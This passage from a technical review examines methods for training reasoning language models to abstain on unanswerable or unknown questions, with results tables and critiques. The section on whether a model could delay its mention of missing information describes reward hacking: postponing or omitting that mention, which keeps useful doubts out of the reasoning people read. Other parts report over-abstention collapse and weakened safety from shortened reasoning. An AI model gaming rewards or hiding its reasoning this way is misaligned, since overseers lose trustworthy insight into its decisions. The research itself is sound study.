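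Some of the published responses read like recitation. Asked who created *Rumpole of the Bailey*, the BARREL version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote that it had "systematically examined multiple possibilities", wording from the Meta sample in GPT-4's instructions. The examples for known questions also affected the wording of responses. After SFT, the Llama model remarked that Harvard's founding date "aligns with the reference answer", although it had not been given one.

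The published averages help test whether a model declines the questions it would have got wrong. If it does, its accuracy on the rest should rise. The figures below are correct answers as a share of attempted questions.

| Model | Fine-tuned on R1's reasoning | BARREL, SFT only | Plain GRPO | Full BARREL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39% | 39% | 47% | 58% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25% | 25% | 29% | 53% |
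| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 44% | 51% | 72% |

After SFT, the BARREL models declined 15% to 18% of the questions, yet were no more accurate on the rest than models that declined almost none. This is what one would expect if they had learned to sound uncertain without learning when to be. However, the two sets of examples also differ in other ways that could affect accuracy. After GRPO, the BARREL models were 11 to 24 points more accurate on the questions they attempted than models trained with plain GRPO. The objection therefore seems right about the written examples, but the reward corrects much of the resulting error in deciding whether to answer.

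Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 revise incorrect reasoning from the Llama model into the BARREL format. Training on these examples instead gave lower reliability after SFT (41.2 compared with 46.6) and slightly higher reliability after GRPO (63.2 compared with 61.6), though the second difference is little more than the variation between seeds. GPT-4 still wrote the doubts, so the objection remains. But the results suggest that the source of the examples matters little after GRPO.

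None of this shows that the written reasons cause the decision. BARREL's reward depends only on the outcome, so a model could decide based on an internal sign of uncertainty and then write the usual paragraph about missing evidence. The researchers leave monitoring the reasoning itself to future work.

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by rewarding a model for judging its own draft answers correctly. The model reasons to a draft answer, writes a short reflection on whether the draft is reliable, and then answers or abstains. Training adds a point to the reward if the reflection's verdict is correct and subtracts one if it is wrong. On school mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the share of wrong drafts that the model judged reliable from 28% to 19%. When the training also rewarded appropriate abstention, the share fell from 20% to 11%. Accuracy on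 attempted questions rose by only 0.4 points in each case, so more accurate reflections had little effect on the final answers.

### Successors and a failed replication

Later methods share BARREL's aim but reward abstention under different conditions. For each question, Huang and colleagues sample 16 responses from the current model. The model gains a point for abstaining if none of them is correct and loses a point if any is. This resembles BARREL's rule for labelling questions, but the assessment of each question is updated as the model learns. On four tests of mathematics and common sense, between 78% and 83% of the trained model's abstentions were on questions that it also failed in 64 further attempts.

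*BAPO* (2026) applies a similar group-based reward to agents that search for information. It suspends the reward early in training so that the agent doesn't adopt "I don't know" as a shortcut before it has learned to search well. *KARL* (2026), which trains models on factual questions, calls the same danger an "abstention trap".

*BAPO* also checks abstentions by counting how many of the declined questions a model trained with plain GRPO gets wrong. The averages allow a rough version of this check for BARREL. If the Llama model's extra abstentions only replaced answers that plain GRPO gave, about 78% of those answers were wrong.

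Too much abstention is also a danger in practice. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) tried to reproduce KnowRL, a related method that also uses SFT followed by GRPO. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and it adds a score for the facts in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Without that extra score, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 67%.

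In four runs, the model ended up declining 97% to 100% of questions, and its average response shrank from 344 tokens to 89. Three of those runs skipped SFT or used training settings that differed from the paper's, and the fourth included SFT but used the settings in the released code. Another run, with SFT and the paper's settings, abstained only about 0.2% of the time. KnowRL's released model did reproduce its published accuracy gain on SimpleQA.

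BARREL's lower reward for abstaining should make it less prone to this collapse, and its five runs, which differed only in seed, gave broadly similar results. But the KnowRL runs diverged when the training settings changed, and BARREL's runs didn't test such changes.

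## How can a model learn to stop once it sees that information is missing?

Reasoning models sometimes detect that a question lacks a necessary fact but answer it anyway. One training method makes the model state whether the question can be answered before trying to solve it. Another lowers the reward for reasoning that continues after the first mention of missing information. Both methods made models abstain more often and write much less. However, a plain instruction in the prompt produced most of the first method's gain in one model. An ordinary reward for correct outcomes raised abstention about as much as the second method did.

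### The detection-to-abstention gap

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, split abstention on underspecified questions into two steps:

$$P(\text{abstains}) = P(\text{detects}) \times P(\text{abstains} \mid \text{detects}).$$

A judge model checks whether each response recognises that information is missing, and a second check determines whether the final answer is an abstention. The researchers divide the abstention rate by the detection rate to get the last factor, the share of responses that abstain after detecting the gap. This is valid only if every response that abstains has also detected the gap, which was true of all 200 abstentions their annotators checked.

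R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected that information was missing in 45.3% of cases and abstained in 18.6%, or about 41% of the cases where it detected the problem. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the corresponding figures were 52.9%, 21.1% and about 40%.

The gap between noticing missing information and abstaining is only part of the problem. The 14B model noticed the missing information but answered anyway on 26.7% of the questions, and it showed no sign of noticing on 54.7%. Even if it had abstained every time it noticed, it would still have answered more than half of the questions. The full DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt far more often in Fan and colleagues' experiment, but the two experiments used different questions and judges.

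### A verdict before the solution

Gu and colleagues call their method Judge-Then-Solve. The model must begin its reasoning with a short block in which it lists what the question provides, checks whether anything necessary is missing, and ends with the word "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop reasoning at once and abstain. Otherwise it solves the problem as usual.

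In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices, and the question asks how many slices are left. The block lists the two fractions and the two slices, followed by the observation that the number of slices in the whole pizza is not given and the conclusion that the question is unanswerable. The final answer then specifies what is missing.

Training starts with SFT on 1,091 examples in this format, which GPT-5.2 wrote after being told whether each question was answerable. GRPO follows, with eight responses to each question and a reward that has four parts:

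$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{length}}.$$

A response earns one point for following the format and another if its behaviour matches its verdict. The task reward counts only if the response earns both points. The table gives the totals for such responses, before the length term.

| Question | Response | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | Abstains | 1 | 3 |
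| Underspecified | Answers | 0 | 2 |
| Answerable | Answers correctly | 1 | 3 |
| Answerable | Answers wrongly | 0 | 2 |
| Answerable | Abstains | −1 | 1 |

A response that says the question is unanswerable and then answers it gets only the format point. This penalises the behaviour that creates the gap between noticing that information is missing and abstaining.

The model can earn the format and consistency points whichever verdict it gives, so they don't affect when abstaining is the better choice. For a model that can explain what is missing, the threshold for abstaining is the same as in *Abstain-R1*, so here too the model should guess when a question is clearly answerable but too hard for it.

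The length term applies only to failures. Let L̃ be a response's length on a scale from 0 for the shortest failure of its kind in the batch to 1 for the longest. Then

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0.2\,(0.5-\tilde L) & \text{if underspecified and answered} \\ 0.2\,(\tilde L-0.5) & \text{if answerable and not answered correctly} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If three unsupported answers have 500, 1,500 and 2,500 tokens, they receive +0.1, 0 and −0.1. Failures on answerable questions receive these rewards in reverse order, to encourage the model to reason longer before giving up or answering. Length does not affect the reward for correct answers or proper abstentions.

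GRPO can magnify this small term, as it can other length penalties. If all eight responses to an underspecified question follow the format but answer anyway, their rewards differ only because of length, so training reinforces quick guessing on that question. The SFT stage should make such groups less common.

### How much the verdict added

Gu and colleagues trained both models on Fan and colleagues' missing-premise problems, then tested them on held-out problems of the same kind and on parts of AbstentionBench that cover history, mathematics, graduate-level science and medicine. The first three columns of figures in the table are for underspecified questions, and the last is for answerable ones.

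| Model and method | Detected | Abstained | Average tokens | Correct, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 2,606 | 91.8% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 715 | 89.1% |
| GRPO with the task reward only | 64.7% | 52.7% | 1,765 | 90.3% |
| SFT and GRPO with length term, no verdict | 67.9% | 61.1% | 800 | 91.8% |
| Judge-Then-Solve, no length term | 80.5% | 79.7% | 522 | 87.0% |
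| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 349 | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 2,839 | 97.5% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 960 | 94.0% |
| GRPO with the task reward only | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1,200 | 96.1% |
| SFT and GRPO with length term, no verdict | 78.0% | 69.2% | 437 | 95.0% |
| Judge-Then-Solve, no length term | 70.3% | 67.7% | 694 | 94.9% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 343 | 93.4% |

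The full method raised the 14B model's abstention rate from 18.6% to 88.5%. The gain was 27 points smaller when training included SFT and the length term but no verdict. The explicit check also nearly doubled the model's detection of missing information.

The 30B model gained much less from the verdict. Judge-Then-Solve reached 72.4%, only 3 points more than the version without the verdict. Gu and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so that difference could easily be chance. The instruction in the prompt reached 65.8% without any training. It told the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information, to say so if it didn't, and otherwise to answer in as few tokens as possible. Judge-Then-Solve still used far fewer tokens, 343 compared with 960 for the prompt.

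After training, both models abstained in over 99% of the cases in which they detected missing information. Much of this result comes from the format, because a model that must stop after writing "unanswerable" has little opportunity to notice missing information and still answer. The overall abstention rate is a better guide, and the 30B model still failed to abstain on more than a quarter of the underspecified questions. It is also unclear how large a gap ordinary GRPO left between detection and abstention in this model, because the paper gives the detection rate as 69.4% in one place and 77.8% in another.

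The drop in correct answers to answerable questions may be larger than the last column shows. After SFT alone, the 30B model answered 76.8% of the answerable questions, yet the paper lists 89.0% as correct. Unless this is an error, the percentages of correct answers must count only the questions the model answered. If they do so throughout, the 14B model went from solving 92% of all answerable questions to about 80%, and the 30B model from 97.5% to about 88%. With the instruction in the prompt, the 30B model would have solved about 93%.

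SFT alone also made the 30B model far too cautious, since it declined 23% of the questions it should have answered. After GRPO it declined about 5%. The penalty for abstaining on answerable questions probably explains most of this drop.

Gu and colleagues also suggest that their method keeps models uncertain about facts they would otherwise make up. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. On underspecified questions, average entropy was 0.36 before training and 0.63 after it. In one geometry problem, entropy was highest where the trained model wrote about how the points were chosen, which the question didn't specify. But the averages include every token, and the responses from before training contain long calculations whose tokens are mostly easy to predict. Cutting those calculations would raise the average even if the model's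 uncertainty about the missing facts stayed the same.

### Rewarding an early stop

Tsvilodub and colleagues let the model reason in its own way and put the incentive to stop into the reward. Their method is called SURE, for sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency. A judge model reads the reasoning sentence by sentence and marks the first one that mentions missing information. If that is sentence k of n, the reward is

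$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\cdot\text{acc} - 0.5\cdot\frac{n-k}{n},$$

where acc is 1 for a correct answer or a proper abstention and 0 for anything else. The fraction is the share of the reasoning that comes after the first mention. Suppose a model first notes a missing number in sentence 10 and then stops either at sentence 12 or at sentence 40:

| Total sentences | Share after the first mention | Reward if it abstains | Reward if it answers |
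|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 75% | 0.63 | 0.13 |

Stopping early adds 0.29 to the reward here, but a correct response always scores above 0.5 and an incorrect one never does, so the model can't score higher by being wrong quickly than by being right.

This also gives GRPO a training signal when every response in a group correctly abstains. If the reward were for accuracy alone, those responses would all have an advantage of zero. Under SURE, training favours the ones that ended soonest after identifying the missing information.

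The same formula applies to answerable questions. If the judge finds no mention of missing information, the fraction counts as zero, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for a wrong one, however long the reasoning. But if the model suggests in sentence 10 of 40 that something may be missing, then rules this out and solves the problem, it earns 0.63 instead of 1.

Mistakes by the judge can have the same effect. On about 700 sentences labelled by one of the researchers, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sentences that mention missing information and on those that don't) was 87%. Because the reward depends on the first marked sentence, a single false alarm can change it, and longer solutions have more chances of one. If the judge wrongly marked just 5% of ordinary sentences, and its errors were independent, a 40-sentence solution would have an 87% chance of at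 least one false alarm. SURE would then act partly as a length penalty on answerable questions.

The results are consistent with this. Reasoning on answerable questions became 35% shorter under SURE, but training the same models for accuracy alone did not shorten it. However, habits learned on underspecified questions could also have carried over to answerable ones.

### Could a model delay the mention?

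Because the reward depends on how much reasoning follows the first mention of the missing information, a model can also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later. If it first mentions the missing number in sentence 38 of 40 and then abstains, it gets a reward of 0.975. That is more than it would get for mentioning the gap in sentence 10 and stopping at sentence 12, even though the 40-sentence response is over three times as long.

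An even simpler way to avoid the deduction is to mention the gap late. To save computation, the judge reads only the first 1,000 tokens of the reasoning, so a model that first mentions the gap after that point, or only in the final answer, earns the full 1 for abstaining. Among wrong responses, a guess that follows an early mention of the gap earns less than the 0.5 given to a guess that never mentions it, which discourages the model from writing down a doubt that would be useful to anyone reading its reasoning.

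Tsvilodub and colleagues checked whether training made the models delay their first mention of the missing information. In the three models with about 4 billion parameters, the first mention came at about the same point as before training, and in an 8-billion-parameter model it came earlier. Total response length fell in all four, so their higher rewards seem to have come from stopping sooner. The check would miss responses whose reasoning no longer mentions the missing information, because they have no first mention to measure.

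### Comparison with simpler rewards

The researchers trained the same four models with two other rewards. One was based on accuracy alone. The other deducted 0.0001 for each token above an allowance of 200 tokens for the smaller models and 512 for the larger one. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and they used no SFT stage. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Training | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
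|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |

SURE cut reasoning by 53% on unanswerable questions and 35% on answerable ones, an average of 44%. The length penalty cut far more tokens but reduced accuracy three times as much. Models trained with SURE were also better at writing more when asked. When a new prompt asked for detailed reasoning, the smaller models trained with SURE added 354 tokens on unanswerable questions, compared with 103 for those trained with the length penalty.

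All three rewards improved abstention, but the paper reports two different average gains. The abstract gives 14.7% for SURE, while the results section gives 0.175, or 17.5 percentage points, right after describing all three rewards together. Most likely, 17.5 is the average over the three rewards and 14.7 is the figure for SURE alone. This fits the more detailed results, in which the other two rewards often led to more abstention than SURE.

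The next table shows those results. The school mathematics figures are averages of all four models' separate scores. The AbstentionBench figures cover the three smaller models and leave out subjective questions and questions with false premises.

| Training | Abstention recall, school mathematics | Accuracy, school mathematics | Abstention recall, AbstentionBench | Accuracy, AbstentionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
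| Original models | – | – | 69% | 72% |
| Accuracy only | 71% | 76% | 85% | 69% |
| SURE | 69% | 73% | 77% | 72% |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 73% | 69% | 84% | 64% |

On school mathematics, training for accuracy alone did slightly better than SURE on both measures but used far more tokens. On AbstentionBench, SURE produced fewer proper abstentions than the other rewards but didn't reduce accuracy on the answerable questions. On subjective questions and false premises, recall rose from 46% to 61% with SURE and to 73% with each of the others. The better choice depends on whether it is worse to miss an abstention or to fail to answer an answerable question.

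The main reason to use SURE is therefore that it saves tokens without the accuracy loss of a uniform length penalty. The savings come after training. Training itself takes more GPU time because the judge has to read so many sentences. Phi-4-mini took 356 GPU hours to train with SURE, compared with 302 with accuracy alone and 201 with the length penalty.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested copies of the SURE models from earlier in training, to match the computation used by the length penalty. The earlier copies of the three smaller models solved 92% to 95% of the school problems, but the final versions solved only 72% to 76%. Such a large drop is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 3 points from the original models. Either accuracy rose well above its starting level and then fell, or the researchers scored the earlier copies differently.

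### Intervening without retraining

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, leave the model's parameters unchanged and intervene while it reasons. They use five models, the edited competition problems from Synthetic Unanswerable Math, and a set of easier word problems called UMWP.

Liu and colleagues start by examining in more detail how models fail. When R1-Distill-Llama-8B received unanswerable competition problems, it abstained on 17% and invented an answer for 28%. On the other 55%, it was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, an outcome they call cognitive fixation. For example, the model might identify an undefined operation, then repeatedly return to the wording of the question.

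The researchers interrupted such responses at each "wait" and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases of fixation, the model could then say "I don't know". They also asked it to explain why the question was unanswerable, and many explanations were correct. This second result is weaker evidence that the model had already noticed the problem, because the researchers revealed that the question was unanswerable when they asked why.

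Better evidence comes from the model's internal activations. Liu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations in one layer, on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. For the activations x_s at token s, it calculates a weighted sum with weights θ and converts it into a probability with the function σ. The estimate after t tokens is the average so far:

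$$\hat u_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\sigma(\theta\cdot x_s).$$

By the end of the reasoning, the probes for most models sorted over 80% of the questions correctly. They also worked well on the easier word problems, which weren't in their training data.

The method checks this estimate at the end of each segment of reasoning. If the estimate is above a threshold, a program inserts an instruction that forbids unstated assumptions, warns that the question may lack information, and tells the model to reply "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on something missing. The program also makes the model finish its reasoning early. The table shows what each part contributed for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the unanswerable competition problems.

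| Version | Abstained | Invented an answer | Reached the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21% | 25% | 54% |
| Early finish only | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| Instruction only | 50% | 16% | 34% |
| Both | 74% | 15% | 11% |

Stopping the model early without the instruction turned some cases of endless reasoning into abstentions and others into guesses. Two existing early-stopping methods designed for answerable questions also led to more invented answers.

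With both parts, abstention on the competition problems rose in all five models, from 17–54% to 61–78%. The models used 31–54% fewer tokens on these questions, and their accuracy on answerable ones changed by at most 2.5 points. On the easier word problems, abstention rose by 7 to 30 points. The training and test questions for the competition results came from the same dataset. The researchers also used different thresholds, 0.6 for the competition problems and 0.5 for the word problems, but someone using the method on mixed questions would need a single threshold that suits all of them.

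Tsvilodub and colleagues got much less encouraging results when they tried the method on Qwen3-4B-Thinking with 1,000 questions of the kinds used to train SURE:

| Version | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it should have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.4% | – |
| With the probe | 79.2% | 33.3% |
| Trained with SURE | 83.4% | 18.4% |

Their prompt already told the model to stop and abstain if information was missing, so the intervention had less to improve. The questions also covered much more than mathematics, which may have made them harder for the probe to separate. The result comes from a single model, tested by the developers of the competing method. Still, the high rate of false abstention suggests that a probe needs testing on the questions people will ask in practice.

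Unlike training, the intervention requires only a small classifier, and an operator can change the threshold or switch it off. But it needs the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide. Users of those models can still put an instruction in the prompt.

### What to say after stopping

A model that has identified the missing information can often do more than decline to answer. In the pizza problem, Bill and Mark receive 7/12 of the pizza between them, so if the pizza has n slices, 5n/12 − 2 slices are left. The model could give this formula or ask how many slices there were.

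*Ask, Condition or Abstain* builds this preference into the reward for underspecified questions:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | 1.0 |
| Gives a formula in terms of the missing fact | 0.6 |
| Abstains | 0.3 |
| Answers after stating an assumption | −0.3 |
| Answers with made-up information | −1.0 |

Under Judge-Then-Solve, the formula would have received a lower reward than a plain refusal. The judge used in training is instructed to count a formula with variables as an answer, so the response would have received no task reward.

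With the graded reward, plain abstention became common early in training, while questions and formulas became more common only gradually. The paper compares this reward with a simpler one for saying "I don't know" when a question has a missing premise. On a test of 274 such questions, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 with the graded reward and 48.7 with the simpler one, and Qwen3-14B scored 57.2 and 49.4. The test ranks responses in the same order as the graded reward, which favours models trained with that reward. But Qwen3-8B also solved more ordinary school problems with the graded reward (91.5%) than with the simpler one (88.0%).

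## What does the training cost in accuracy, helpfulness and reliability elsewhere?

Models trained to abstain also decline some questions they could have answered. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points with SURE and at least 4 with Judge-Then-Solve. With BARREL, the share of all questions answered correctly was up to 6.5 points lower than with training for accuracy alone. These losses don't show whether the models became better at choosing when to abstain or just abstained more often. In tests that separate the two effects, models did get somewhat better at choosing, but withholding the least confident answers of a model without abstention training often works equally well. Fine-tuning can also make long answers less informative, weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, or teach abstention that disappears when the prompt changes.

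### Better choices or more abstentions?

One way to tell is to plot a model's abstention recall against its attempt rate, the share of answerable questions that it tries to answer. An ideal model would score 100% on both. A model can raise its recall without any judgement by withholding answers at random, but its attempt rate then falls too. Suppose it starts with recall C and attempt rate A, and random withholding lowers the attempt rate to A′. It has kept a fraction A′/A of its answers to both kinds of question, so its recall becomes

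$$C' = 1 - (1-C)\,\frac{A'}{A}.$$

On the plot, this is a straight line from the model's starting point to the corner where it declines everything. Training has improved the model's choices if the trained model lies above that line.

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) includes such a plot for 27 language models, using 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. A search program gave each model five passages from the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. That version contains the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 are about later additions to the game. For example, one question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides, but the wiki had no page on that item until July 2025.

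Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, which counts as a correct abstention. Qwen3 32B answered 0 points, stating that the item did not exist. This does not count as a correct abstention, because the model had no basis for that claim.

The researchers also tested three small models that others had fine-tuned to abstain. Two of them, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, had learned to answer only from supplied documents. The third was the *Abstain-R1* model. In the table, the attempt rates of the two starting models are calculated from their published scores. Scores in the last column include half credit for partly correct answers.

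| Model | Abstention recall | Attempt rate | Score on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved these three models along the existing trade-off between recall and attempt rate without improving it. At any given attempt rate, none of them clearly beat the best recall among the ordinary models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, matched Abstain-R1's recall while attempting more of the answerable questions.

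That comparison is demanding because most of the best ordinary models are much larger, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started well below them. Gemma 4 26B-A4B attempted about as many answerable questions as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct but had twice the recall, at 73.7%. If Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had withheld answers at random until it attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions, its recall would have been about 71%. Trust-Align 3B reached 89.3%. The corresponding figures for the 7B model are 81% and 89.7%. Training therefore improved the models' choice of which questions to decline, but it also made them attempt far fewer answerable questions.

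Abstain-R1 looks better when compared with the untrained model using the same prompt. The researchers ran Abstain-R1 with the prompt template it was trained on, and that template alone raised the untrained model's recall from 35.7% to 75.7% and cut its attempt rate to 75.9%. With the template held fixed, training raised recall by another 12 points and lowered the attempt rate by less than 3 points. Withholding that many more answers at random would have raised recall by about 1 point.

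The models were much worse at choosing which answerable questions to decline. On the 395 that Trust-Align 3B declined, its starting model scored 43.2%, not far below its 49.1% on all 700. For the 7B model, the figures were 52.4% and 57.9%. The Trust-Align models therefore gave up many answers that were about as good as the ones they kept. This is partly by design, because they were trained to decline whenever the documents lacked the answer, even if they could have answered without them.

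This test covers only three small fine-tuned models and one video game, and it doesn't include BARREL, SURE or Judge-Then-Solve. The models' developers also trained them for different conditions. Abstain-R1's training included no supplied documents, and the Trust-Align models weren't meant to use their own knowledge. The search program missed the relevant passage for 9% of the answerable questions, so some abstentions counted as false may have been reasonable.

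The trade-off isn't fixed either. Thakur and colleagues found that giving the ordinary models the five passages raised average recall from 17.1% to 56.4% and the average attempt rate from 90.6% to 97.3%. When models could request up to two further rounds of passages, recall fell to 46.4%, and the score on answerable questions rose by less than a point. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, then found a page about Magma Cubes and answered as if they were the same thing.

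### What a threshold on ordinary answers can do

An untrained model can also abstain if a separate program hides its least confident answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* uses this method, called selective answering, as a baseline for abstention training. The researchers set the program's threshold so that the untrained model answered the same share of questions as the trained one, then compared error rates on the questions each model answered.

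Comparing two models' error rates can mislead if they answer different shares of the questions. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has the lower error rate, but the second might do equally well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

At a matched share, a trained model can have fewer errors for two reasons. It may decline more of the questions it would have got wrong, or it may answer better. Let e be the original model's error rate on all questions and c the share that the trained model answers. Let D be the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong, and G the errors that training corrected minus those it introduced, as a share of answered questions. The error rate among answered questions is then

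$$\frac{e-(1-c)D}{c}-G.$$

For example, suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong before training. After training, it declines to answer 30 questions, 24 of which it used to get wrong. Among the 70 it still answers, it corrects 5 more answers than it newly gets wrong, which leaves 11 errors, or 16%. With the same abstentions but no improvement in its answers, it would have made 16 errors, or 23%.

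The researchers retrained three models with TruthRL's rewards and tested each on three sets of factual questions. On average, the original model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL models declined. When the researchers instead hid answers with a low average token probability, only 59.5% of the hidden answers were wrong. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, did about as well as TruthRL, at 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers. It corrected more answers than it made wrong, and the difference was about 5% of the answered questions.

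This suggests training the model only to be accurate and leaving abstention to the separate program. The table gives average error rates among answered questions. Each row uses the share of questions that the abstention-trained model answered. The UCPO method adjusts its reward for abstaining during training.

| Abstention training | Error rate after that training | Original model with semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
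|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than the original model with a good confidence estimate, while TruthRL did better. Compared with accuracy training plus a probe that reads the model's activations, TruthRL was slightly ahead on two models but about 5 points behind on Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model tested, when averaged over three versions of TruthRL's reward.

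These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering factual questions without documents, so they don't cover underspecified questions. Selective answering also can't shorten the reasoning, because the program shows or hides an answer only after the model has completed it. Using semantic entropy adds computation because the model must generate several answers to each question.

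### Less detail in long answers

A model that writes several paragraphs can avoid errors by leaving things out. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two reasoning models on short and long answers. For a short answer, the reward was 1 if correct, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 if wrong, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being correct is above 10%. A long answer earned a point only if a judge model found support for every claim in it, with a deduction of up to 0.2 for giving little information.

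That rule strongly favours short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, and the claims are independent, an answer with 14 claims has a 49% chance of earning the point, while one with 5 claims has a 77% chance. The shorter answer therefore scores higher on average, even after the full deduction.

Multiplying the published number of claims per response by the share that were correct shows how much true information the models gave:

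| Model and test | Claims, before and after | Correct, before and after | Correct claims per response, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, questions about a supplied text | 8.5, 4.2 | 84%, 93% | 7.1, 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6, 14.7 | 90%, 97% | 20.3, 14.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 16.6, 8.0 | 29%, 76% | 4.8, 6.1 |
| MiMo-7B, questions about a supplied text | 14.2, 5.4 | 85%, 94% | 12.1, 5.1 |
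| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3, 15.9 | 85%, 91% | 19.7, 14.5 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 19.7, 11.3 | 19%, 27% | 3.8, 3.1 |

In five of the six cases, the model made fewer correct claims after training. Where most claims were already correct, training removed roughly a quarter to more than half of the correct claims and improved accuracy moderately. The exception was Qwen3-4B on FActScore, which asks for biographies. Over 70% of its claims there were wrong before training, and afterwards the number of correct claims rose even though the total number of claims halved. When Wang and colleagues added a reward for making more claims, answers became longer but less accurate.

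After the training, MiMo-7B's accuracy on two years of AIME mathematics problems rose by 13 to 16 points, while Qwen3-4B's stayed the same on one year and fell by 2.5 points on the other. Qwen3-4B lost about 7 points on each year in a version of the training that ignored the reasoning. The researchers suspect that the mathematics problems they used in training were of lower quality than Qwen3-4B's original training data, so abstention training may not have caused the losses.

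### Side effects of shorter reasoning

Developers usually test methods for shortening reasoning only on accuracy and length. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) also measured how often a model recognises that a supplied text doesn't answer the question, how often it responds safely to 400 harmful requests (which is separate from abstention), and how accurately it answers questions in 29 languages.

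L1 uses reinforcement learning to control how long a model reasons, and Thinkless uses it to teach a model when to reason at all. VeriThinker trains a model to check solutions, and TokenSkip leaves out less useful tokens. The simplest method adds "Be concise." to the prompt. The researchers also trained their own variant, described below. The table shows some of their results.

| Model and method | Recognised missing answers | Safe responses | Multilingual accuracy |
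|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, original | 51.0% | 21.5% | 26.2% |
| L1 | 34.6% | 20.3% | 25.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, original | 53.2% | 18.3% | 20.6% |
| Thinkless | 36.4% | 15.3% | 19.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, original | 60.2% | 30.5% | 35.5% |
| L1 | 56.4% | 29.0% | 39.7% |
| VeriThinker | 62.8% | 29.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 75.8% | 68.8% | 65.9% |
| L1 | 79.0% | 58.8% | 68.2% |
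| "Be concise." | 73.4% | 63.0% | 69.0% |
| TokenSkip | 75.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| The researchers' variant | 75.0% | 65.0% | 65.6% |

The two smallest models became 16 to 17 points worse at recognising missing answers. The larger models changed by no more than 4 points, and Qwen3-8B improved with L1. But the L1 version of Qwen3-8B became 10 points less safe, which a developer who tested only abstention would have missed.

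Shorter reasoning can't explain all of these losses, because some models wrote more on these tests than before. Thinkless averaged 691 tokens on the questions with missing answers, compared with 487 for the original model. On the harmful requests, telling Qwen3-8B to be concise increased its average from 682 tokens to 880. Zeng and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that training may overwrite what the model had learned about safety, or that the reasoning lets it reconsider a harmful response.

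They also propose a score that combines quality and length, but it can hide a serious loss. With Q for the result on a test and L for the average number of tokens, the score is

$$E=\left(\frac{Q_{\text{new}}}{Q_{\text{old}}}\right)^{2}\sqrt{\frac{L_{\text{old}}}{L_{\text{new}}}},$$

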